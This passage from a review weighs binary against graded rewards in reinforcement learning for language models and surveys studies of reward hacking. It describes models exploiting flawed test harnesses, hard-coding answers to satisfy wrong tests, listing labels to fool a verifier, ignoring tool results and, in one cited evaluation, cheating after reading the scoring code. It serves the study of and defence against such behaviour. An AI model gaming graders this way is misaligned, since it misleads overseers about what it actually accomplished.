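Jayadas and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They compared rewards based on exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the reference. They trained the agents on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking two to four facts, and tested them on seven benchmarks with 51,713 questions in total. The agents trained with the exact-match reward had the lowest exact-match scores with all three random seeds. If the three rewards were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 27.

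A plausible reason is that F1 breaks many of the ties that exact match leaves within a group. The untrained model averaged 9.2% on the seven benchmarks, and GRPO compared only five attempts per question. If each attempt independently had a 9.2% chance of matching exactly, all five would miss, and so tie, 62% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite with larger models. When they trained agents with F1, the score sometimes dropped sharply because the agents stopped giving answers, while accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues attribute this to missing and wrong answers both earning zero reward. This explanation seems incomplete, because a missing answer also earns zero with exact match, and F1 gives partial credit to many wrong answers, which should encourage answering.

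Subtracting 0.1 when the agent didn't search and another 0.1 when it didn't answer prevented the collapse. F1 with these penalties beat exact match by 42.9% to 42.2% on the larger model and 32.1% to 29.7% on the smaller one. But exact match was trained without them, so the penalties could account for the whole improvement.

Jayadas and colleagues discuss the conflict between the two studies. Their plain F1 reward had no protection against missing answers either, yet it didn't lead to a collapse. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because F1 won in another single-run comparison they cite, on a 7-billion-parameter model. They leave open what triggers the collapse.

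The choice of algorithm may also matter. With PPO's learned baseline, a failed attempt can still cause an update when every other attempt at the question fails, so breaking ties is less valuable than in GRPO. The two studies also used different models and training questions, so we can't tell whether the algorithm explains their different results.

Kumar and colleagues used a version of PPO that gives separate credit for writing a search query, extracting facts from the results and answering. Replacing the exact-match reward with F1 raised the average over five benchmarks by only 0.2 points, but the effect varied with the kind of question. Accuracy rose from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, both of which ask for facts, so the other three benchmarks must have lost about 2 points in total.

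Accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial tables. Kumar and colleagues point out that one wrong digit can make an answer wrong even if it overlaps heavily with the reference. If the reference is "12.4 million", the answer "14.2 million" still has an F1 of 0.5. A developer training on questions about both names and numbers might do better with F1 for the names and exact match for the numbers.

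### A finer grade from the same six attempts

In *R3S*, a model translates English mathematics problems into other languages, and then learns to solve the translated problems in those languages. To score a translation, the model tries to solve the translated problem six times, reasoning in English. The binary reward is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does. The graded reward also takes into account how often the model solved the original problem:

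- 1 if accuracy on the translation is less than 20 percentage points below accuracy on the original
- 0.5 if it is lower than that but above zero
- 0 if every attempt fails

The graded version scored 0.6 points lower than the binary one on MMATH, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, even though it should detect translations that make a problem harder without making it impossible. Liu and colleagues suggest that six attempts are too few to estimate the two accuracies reliably.

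A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, and a perfect translation leaves that chance unchanged. *R3S* trains only on translations of problems that the model solved at least twice in six attempts. For these problems, the graded reward gives a perfect translation 0.5 instead of 1 about 20% of the time by chance, while the binary reward wrongly gives it 0 less than 2% of the time. More attempts would make the grades more reliable, so the graded reward might then do better.

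The 0.6-point difference may be noise. Shortening the hints that *R3S* uses in another part of training, from about 200 tokens to about 100, lowered the score by a similar 0.5 points. Removing translation from the training updates lowered it by only 2.8 points, which limits how much a better translation reward could add.

### Does the measure favour one reward?

A possible bias in F1 tests toward models trained with F1 can't explain why the search studies disagree. F1 training led to higher exact-match scores in Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, and to lower F1 scores in Xu and colleagues'.

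The size of the gap still depends on the measure. In Xu and colleagues' results, exact-match training with the larger model led by 3.1 points measured by exact match and 2.5 points measured by F1. With the smaller model, it led by 0.9 points measured by exact match and 0.2 points measured by F1.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a more serious discrepancy. A search agent's F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

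The definition of exact match can also favour one reward over the other. Kumar and colleagues accept a longer answer if it contains the full reference and the reference is a name of several words, which favours models that write longer answers. Early in Xu and colleagues' training, answers averaged 2.85 tokens with F1 as the reward and 2.42 with exact match. If F1 also lengthened answers from Kumar and colleagues' model, the rule may have slightly raised that model's score.

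### When more than the reward's scale changes

Most papers can't isolate the effect of grading because they introduce it together with other changes. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, compared a 0-or-1 reward with a graded one under GRPO. For questions with short answers, the graded reward has three parts:

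- between −1 and 1 for tool calls and answers that a program can read
- 0.1 for correct formatting
- up to 1 for overlap with the reference answer, measured by BLEU, which counts matching words and sequences of words

For long answers, the graded reward also includes a judge's verdict on whether the answer is free of invented facts.

| Model | Measure | 0-or-1 reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
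| Qwen2.5-3B | Exact match, short answers | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match, short answers | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long answers that match the reference | 51.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Long answers that match the reference | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Long answers without invented facts | 68.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Long answers without invented facts | 89.3% | 90.8% |

The gains in correctness are all below one percentage point. Su and colleagues give the first as 2.74%, which is a relative increase. The long-answer test has only 334 questions, so each gain there is about two questions.

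The largest gain was in avoiding invented facts, and it is the hardest to interpret because only the graded reward included a check for them. With Qwen3-8B, the pass rate rose from 11.7% to 76.7% on questions with several parts and fell by three to four percentage points on the other two types.

With the 0-or-1 reward, about 60% of tasks in each batch produced no learning signal, and the graded reward reduced that share considerably. But some of the extra signal only taught the agent to write readable tool calls. Once every attempt in a group meets the formatting requirements, the formatting credit cancels out, and for short answers the comparison is then between BLEU and exact match. A third run that added the formatting credit to the 0-or-1 reward would show how much grading the answers contributed.

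The differences are larger in *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to reason about the next word in a story. With the binary reward, the model reasons, picks one word and gets 1 if it matches the word in the text. With the soft reward, the model describes the plausible next words. A second, frozen language model reads only that description, and the reward is the probability this second model gives to the actual word.

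Averaged over ten reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.7% after training with the soft reward and 66.4% after training with the binary one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 68.2% and 61.5%. Before training, the models averaged 69.7% and 67.1%, so most of the gap is due to binary training lowering their scores.

The soft reward was used with a different prompt and a second model as scorer, and either could have prevented that damage. A better-controlled binary reward would keep the same prompt and scorer, sample one word from the scorer's probabilities, and give 1 for a match. Its average would equal the soft reward, because the soft reward is the probability of a match. Any remaining difference would come from sampling noise.

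The comparisons with *Forge*'s binary baseline and with Garg and colleagues' finer rating scale have similar problems.

### Confounds in the training environment

A comparison can also depend on conditions that both rewards share. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared exact match with three methods that also assign credit to individual search steps. Exact match alone had the best average in three of five settings. These results concern where to assign credit, not whether to give final answers partial credit, but the study also shows how much the environment matters.

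The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search agents use lacks 295,331 documents needed to answer questions in three common datasets. Of Zhao and colleagues' 9,000 training questions, 3,321 relied on missing evidence. Agents trained on the incomplete copy scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained on a repaired one, and this effect was larger than that of the choice of method. The ranking of methods also changed, and exact match alone fell from first place to third.

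The gap in the documents may also affect F1 and exact match differently. With exact match, 1,624 of the 3,321 questions had no correct attempt, so they produced no update. F1 would give unequal scores to the attempts at many of those questions, and training would then reinforce whichever guess shared the most words with the reference answer. Jayadas and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both used the 2018 copy, so their results might change with a complete one.

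### Long tasks

These comparisons are only a sample, and none involves a long agent task such as repairing software or navigating websites. Xu and colleagues' PPO agent, trained with exact match, averaged about two searches per question. If Fu and colleagues' analysis of long tasks is right, partial credit could matter much more on those tasks than on these short ones.

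## Does partial credit invite reward hacking?

Partial credit could help most on long tasks, but those tasks also give an agent the most chances to earn it without finishing. Several papers report that partial credit led to reward hacking, but the term covers two different problems. In some papers, the model earned partial credit legitimately and then stopped improving, which is stalling. In others, it exploited a flaw in the grader, so its score overstated what it had done.

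The two problems need different remedies. Lowering the reward for partial success makes settling less attractive, whereas cheating calls for a better grader.

*Rubric Dropout*, a 2026 paper on training with rubrics, defines hacking in the narrower sense, as learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. It measures how much that judge overrates the model compared with a stronger judge. A model that honestly settles for partial credit wouldn't count as hacking.

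### Earning partial credit and stopping

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise a program after seeing a test it failed. They used a four-step reward instead of the obvious one, the share of hidden tests the new program passed.

| Share of tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but less than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

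In preliminary studies, the raw pass rate reportedly encouraged "reward hacking" because models learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The only published evidence for this is one sentence, with no training curves, success rates or comparison run. It is also unclear whether the programs were near misses or trivial ones that happened to pass some tests.

The stepped reward makes settling for a partial solution less attractive. Suppose a model has a program that passes 90% of the tests and could try a rewrite that will pass either all or none. If the reward is the raw pass rate, the rewrite raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. With the steps, that threshold falls to 0.3 / 1.1, or about 27%.

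But the full reward also includes 0.1 times the improvement in pass rate over the best earlier program, which brings back some of the continuous grading. The table shows the effect of this term under standard GRPO when the best earlier program passed half the tests. The table leaves out a further reward for formatting and reasoning.

| Tests passed by the four new programs | Advantages with the pass rate | Advantages with steps and improvement |
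|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 100% | −1.07, −0.53, 0, +1.60 | −0.61, −0.58, −0.55, +1.73 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

When one program passes everything, the steps work as intended, making all three partly correct programs less likely. When none does, all four programs get the same 0.2, so the steps change nothing, and GRPO scales the tiny differences in improvement up to full size. The reward for longer reasoning and certain keywords, worth up to 0.1, could easily outweigh improvement differences of 0.01.

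In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem with agents that chain several tool calls to answer a question. Their reward gives up to 1 point for correct formatting, 3 for matching each tool's schema (its name, parameters and data types), 1 if every call runs, and 5 for the right answer. They then scale the total to between 0 and 1. They say that when the right answer carried less weight, models learned to make valid calls without answering correctly, and training stalled.

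The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose one attempt is malformed, two make valid calls but answer wrongly, and one answers correctly.

| Attempt | Points, answer worth 5 | Advantage | Points, answer worth 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.71 |
| Valid calls, wrong answer (two attempts) | 5 | 0 each | 5 | +0.43 each |
| Valid calls, right answer | 10 | +1.41 | 6 | +0.85 |

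With the lower weight, the two wrong answers together get as much positive advantage as the right one. The weight stops mattering once every attempt makes valid calls, because the group then contains at most two reward values. It therefore affects training early on, while some calls are still malformed.

The published evidence on this question is also limited. Kulkarni and colleagues give no results for other answer weights, and they acknowledge that they chose the weights in preliminary tuning and didn't explore how sensitive the results are to them. Both reports are consistent with the theory of stalling, but neither is strong enough evidence to persuade someone who doubts it.

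### Exploiting a flawed test harness

There is much better evidence that models trained with partial credit can learn to cheat. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on competition programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. They deliberately used a flawed test harness, which was incomplete and had three known weaknesses that let a program register passes without solving the problem. They measured real performance with a complete harness that was not used in training.

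The score on the flawed harness rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete one peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of programs were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the flawed harness and less than 0.1 on the complete one. For a period before hacking took over, more programs passed the flawed harness and only part of the complete one.

The model also got better at recognising hacks. Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of them at each stage of training. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% as correct solutions and identified 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. They also asked the model whether each program was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. The share of hacks for which the model clearly answered all three questions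 reached 35% about 40 steps before frequent hacking began, so such questions could provide a useful early warning.

These results don't show that partial credit caused the hacking, because no run used a binary reward. A binary reward would also give full marks to a trick that fools every test. The definition of a hack includes programs that pass only 80% of the flawed tests, and a binary reward would give those nothing. But the results don't separate them from programs that pass all the flawed tests.

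One follow-up experiment suggests that the flaws in the harness mattered more than the partial credit. At about step 180, when 40% of programs were hacks, the researchers switched a copy of the model to rewards from the complete harness. Those rewards also gave partial credit, yet hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps of this training, they switched the model back to the flawed harness, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training with the complete harness had reduced hacking without removing the model's knowledge of how to hack.

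Closing only two of the three loopholes helped less, because the model moved to the remaining one. Sixty steps later, between 49% and 61% of its programs exploited that loophole, depending on which one was left. Capability also mattered, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way ended with a hack rate of 8%, compared with 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in their own models, despite the stepped reward. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests, which made both tests wrong, and gave the models failed tests as feedback. They counted how often a model changed its program to satisfy a wrong test. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 229 before training to 855 after, and the number of times it wrote the wrong answer directly into the program rose from 73 to 435. Adding examples with wrong feedback to the training data cut the total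 to 85. The hidden tests that determined the training reward were correct, so the model had probably learned to trust feedback too much. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a binary or continuous reward, so we can't tell whether the stepped reward made any difference.

### When a judge credits things that aren't there

Rubrics are a form of partial credit, because each criterion an answer meets adds to its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. In a sample of 500 questions, the rubrics averaged about 26 criteria each.

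A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of them that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate | Change in overall quality (1–7 scale) |
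|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, most of the model's gains late in training came from credit that the panel thought it didn't deserve. The rate of such credit rose by about 25 percentage points in medicine for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

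The undeserved credits fall into three groups. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, it treated an implied claim as if the answer had stated it. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic instead of the specific claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

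The rising rates are better evidence of exploitation than the steady ones, because any judge that makes occasional mistakes will newly credit some criteria by accident, even if the model isn't learning to exploit it. The panel can also be wrong. Against labels from human experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of about 80, roughly the same as each panel member. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between similarly accurate judges.

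Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge. They can then see when the policy starts to exploit a particular bias, without using a second judge as ground truth.

Even training with the weaker judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

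Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but the training reward kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the test measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In the four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked.

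### When the rubric leaves things out

The second problem was that the rubrics were incomplete, and a better judge didn't solve it. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7.

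| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, a requirement that stock phrases can often meet. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

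Longer answers contained more false claims, but not necessarily a larger share of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims in total (a correlation of 0.20), but the number of criteria met had almost no relationship with the error rate (−0.01).

The judges' instructions may also make the loss of quality look larger than it is. The judges without rubrics had to rate conciseness, count specific false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. These instructions penalise exactly what the rubrics encouraged. A reader who wanted thorough answers might be less critical, although all three judges rated the trained model lower on factual correctness.

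The same two models were closer on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding errors (22.5%). But the model hadn't trained on those rubrics, so this result doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would help. The researchers suggest adding criteria for undesirable content but haven't tested this. They trained each version only once.

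As with the flawed test harness, there was no comparison with a binary reward. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion would have given this model almost no signal, since its answers initially earned 29% of the rubric's weight. It also wouldn't have fixed the rubric's omissions, because an answer could meet all 26 criteria and still be far too long and contain errors that no criterion mentioned.

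### Do visible scores encourage cheating?

In June 2025, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but in under 1% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. RE-Bench gives continuous scores that an agent can check as it works, so one could read the difference as evidence that graded scores encourage cheating.

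The difference may have other causes. METR thought the likely reason was that the model could read the scoring code on RE-Bench. A model that can see exactly how a score is computed can also see how to fake it, whether the score is continuous or binary. The tasks also differ, and RE-Bench has so few that one that is easy to cheat on can raise the average rate of cheating considerably. The comparison also concerns the scores a finished model sees during a test, so it doesn't show whether partial credit during training made o3 more likely to cheat.

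*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a small later study, confirms the high rate but can't separate these explanations, because it covers only one RE-Bench task. In ten runs, o3 had to speed up a training program, and a language-model judge found cheating in all ten. Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but adding an instruction more specific to the situation reduced the number to three out of ten. The scoring presumably stayed the same, so instructions as well as scoring can strongly affect how often a model cheats.

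### Does every added reward term add something to exploit?

If each term in a reward function gives the policy another way to gain reward, sparse rewards should be safer. The best test of this argument is an experiment in which Kulkarni and colleagues removed parts of their tool-use reward. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, by the number of tool calls required. The overall figure also includes questions that no available tool could answer.

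| Reward | One call | Two calls | Three calls | Six calls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 66.2 |
| Format, answer and execution | 87.3 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 0 | 63.6 |
| Format, answer and schema | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 0 | 71.3 |
| All four | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 90.0 | 98.6 |

The model exploited the execution reward when it was added alone. According to the training logs, it learned to send most questions to a few tools that always ran, so it collected the reward while answering incorrectly. Accuracy on questions that needed a single call fell by seven points.

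Adding the schema reward as well removed the problem, so the reward with the most terms was the hardest to exploit. The reason is less clear. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that schema checks help the model tell good calls from bad ones, but a call to an irrelevant "safe" tool can also match its schema perfectly. Execution may also have counted for more without the schema reward, because they redistributed the weight of each removed term among the others. If they did this in proportion, execution's share rose from 10% to 14%.

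The gain from all four terms was also much smaller on a benchmark that the researchers hadn't designed. On BFCL v3, a test of tool use, the model trained with the full reward scored 68.9%, compared with 66.3% for the one rewarded only for format and answer.

How a new term enters the reward matters more than how many terms there are. Adding a term to a sum can create new ways to earn some reward, while adding a requirement can only reduce the ways to earn the full reward. But each requirement also makes legitimate success rarer, so groups in which every attempt fails become a problem again.

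A reward can also fail because it lacks a term it needs, so fewer terms aren't always safer. The medical rubrics had plenty of terms, and many were easy to satisfy with extra text, which is consistent with the argument for fewer terms. But the model's answers became bloated partly because almost nothing in the reward penalized length or error, and deleting criteria at random wouldn't have fixed that.

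According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* temporarily removes a different random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. If all criteria have equal weight and the same chance of being left out, the average reward is the same as with the full rubric. Dropout may make it harder for a policy to tailor its answers to particular criteria, but it can't add a missing penalty. *RubricArmor* instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training, which could in principle add the penalties that the medical rubrics lacked.

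## Can finer grading prevent reward hacking that binary rewards allow?

Binary rewards can also omit a necessary penalty, because they give full marks to anything that passes, including a right answer that the model reached by a bad method.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, points out that a right answer with flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer also wants valid reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers in eleven leading models' solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers relied on a shortcut, such as guessing a formula. Their automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean.

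Whether Ren and colleagues call a solution a hack can depend heavily on what the problem setter intended. In one example, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes. Prime factorisation is unique, so this proves the answer, but they count it as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory.

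A finer scale can't catch shortcuts that pass every test unless the verifier also checks something new. If a shortcut and a real solution both pass all ten tests, any reward based on the number of tests passed will be the same for both, however many levels it has.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles that describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". An ordinary verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the labels. A model can therefore pass by writing "train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound" and so on, without finding any rule.

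Helff and colleagues expose this by renaming the objects and checking the same output again. For example, train0 might become t1 while its car stays red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An output that passes the first check but fails the second is a shortcut.

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and GPT-5 on only 4. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort but took it 83 times at its highest. Models thought to have been trained without verifiable rewards never took it, but neither did two of the three Olmo models trained with them. The third, Olmo 3.1, was trained this way for longer than its predecessor and took the shortcut 13 times.

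Helff and colleagues got more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming verifier. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the ordinary check then kept climbing while its score on the renaming check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the renaming verifier.

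A stricter condition for passing fixed the problem. Partial credit for each correct label would not have helped, because a complete list gets every label right. The model might have learned the shortcut sooner, since incomplete lists would also have earned credit.

The renaming check may also have a loophole. A model could describe every eastbound train in full, as in "a train is eastbound if it has a short red car and a long blue car, or …". That isn't a general rule, but it would pass both checks, so comparing their results wouldn't reveal it.

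A stricter verifier doesn't always make the model more capable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Both rewards were binary. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about 48% of the suspect passes were programs with real bugs. Yet after 400 steps with five random seeds, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The share of false passes didn't grow, even when training continued to twice as many steps.

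The difference probably arises because listing labels works on every train puzzle, so a model can learn it as a general trick, while a buggy program that passes three tests usually helps with only one task.

### Grading the reasoning

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a miracle step as a sudden jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation and solves it to get x = −827, then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line.

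One study examined a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a binary reward for the final answer. Annotators checked four answers to each of about 170 problems and sorted the flaws behind correct answers into six types. Miracle steps, in which the model jumps to the right answer without deriving it, made up 21 of the 131 flaws. In these cases, the model may have been recalling answers from its earlier training. When it had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws.

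To reward sound reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem. They trained a small reward model to apply the rubrics, and used its score from 0 to 10 as the reward instead of checking the final answer. A correct answer reached by guessing could then score low, and sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could get partial credit.

The table compares the two rewards after 200 training steps. The first two rows give the percentage of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The rest are counts of flaws in correct answers.

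| Measure | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Correct answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions left unchecked | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The increase in the last row may be a side effect of longer solutions, which have more room for small errors. The gain in the second row is large, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a problem needs just one sound solution in 1,024 attempts to count as solved. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the reward model and judged the final reasoning. A comparison with human judgments found no bias toward the rubric-trained model, which makes this overlap less worrying.

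It isn't clear that the eleven reward levels mattered. In a separate test, the reward model detected flawed solutions best when any score below the full 10 marks counted as flawed. With this pass-or-fail cutoff, its F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a language model given a general list of flaws. Rubrics written for each problem therefore seem to help even without intermediate grades.

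The intermediate scores contain information, since the share of flawed solutions fell from 98.2% at a score of 0 to 17.6% at a score of 10. But Mang and colleagues didn't train a model with a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less, which would have shown whether the intermediate scores helped.

When a whole solution gets a single score, a high score also rewards any bad steps in it. In the data behind *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong.

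### Requiring agents to use what they find

Search agents can take a similar shortcut by calling a tool and then ignoring the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They looked for it in DeepResearcher, a research agent trained with rewards for correct format and correct answers, in three ways:

- They tracked the variety of its tool calls. When they trained it with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages.
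- They added an irrelevant tool. Its score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8.
- They replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". The agent continued as though it had found the information.

The last test is the most direct, because an agent might favour one tool for good reasons. But Ma and colleagues give one example of it and don't report a rate.

Their remedy requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite them by number. The reward for a correctly formatted rollout is

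$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{change}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{3}$$

Each step scores 1 if its citations are valid and consistent and −1 otherwise, and the citation reward is the average over the steps. A high reward shows only that the cited documents exist, so an agent could earn one by adding citations just for show.

The second term tests whether the agent's judgment depends on the evidence. After the agent calls some results helpful, the system replaces the cited text with unrelated text and measures the probability of "helpful" again. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent gets a reward of 0.7. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the system inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the probability of "helpful".

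At first, the answer reward is mostly a judge's score for how well the cited evidence supports the answer. As accuracy improves, the reward depends more on whether the answer is correct.

The table gives averages over seven question-answering benchmarks. All three agents had access to the larger set of tools.

| Agent | F1 | Accuracy according to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 52.6 | 60.2 |
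| Proof-of-Use, supervised training only | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 57.2 | 67.4 |

With the irrelevant tool added, the Proof-of-Use agent's biomedical score fell by only 1.7 points, from 45.6 to 43.9. The agent also identified the blanked result as unhelpful and tried another tool. These results fit the claim that it relies more on evidence, but better answers alone wouldn't prove that claim. The agent was also first trained on examples written by GPT-5, which could account for some of its lead over DeepResearcher.

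The reward's second term measures a change in the "helpful" verdict, not in the answer, so an agent could learn to judge documents accurately and still answer from memory. The support score should discourage this early on, but it counts for less as training proceeds.

Late in training, a wrong answer with valid citations and a 0.7 for the second term earns about 0.57, while a correct answer given without any search earns at most 0.33. This resembles the ungated rubric credit that hurt Zhang and colleagues' search agents. *LongTraceRL* (2026) reports a similar problem in training on long documents. Giving evidence credit to wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered the average score from 59.0 to 57.1, and the model increasingly listed names that looked like evidence.

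Testing dependence also applies to reasoning without tools. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short and measured how much its answer changed. After training with answer rewards alone, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. They then added rewards for this dependence and for reasoning that another model could follow to the same answer, which improved both without reducing accuracy.

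### More levels or more checks?

All three remedies check something that the original reward ignored, but only the train experiment keeps the scale the same.

| Remedy | New check | Finer scale too? |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming verifier | The rule works when objects have new names | No |
| Rubric reward | The steps justify the answer | Yes |
| Proof-of-Use | The agent cites evidence, responds to changes in it and gives a supported answer | Yes |

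*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) kept the same verifier but added reward levels when training models to write programs with machine-checked proofs. A binary reward led to 71.0% verified programs, while a reward that also ranked failed attempts by how many proof requirements they met led to 93.5%. On a second task, repairing the annotations that a proof needs, the results were much closer, at 75.2% and 76.7%. Both rewards used the same standard for success, so the extra levels helped the model learn to meet that standard but didn't make it harder to cheat.

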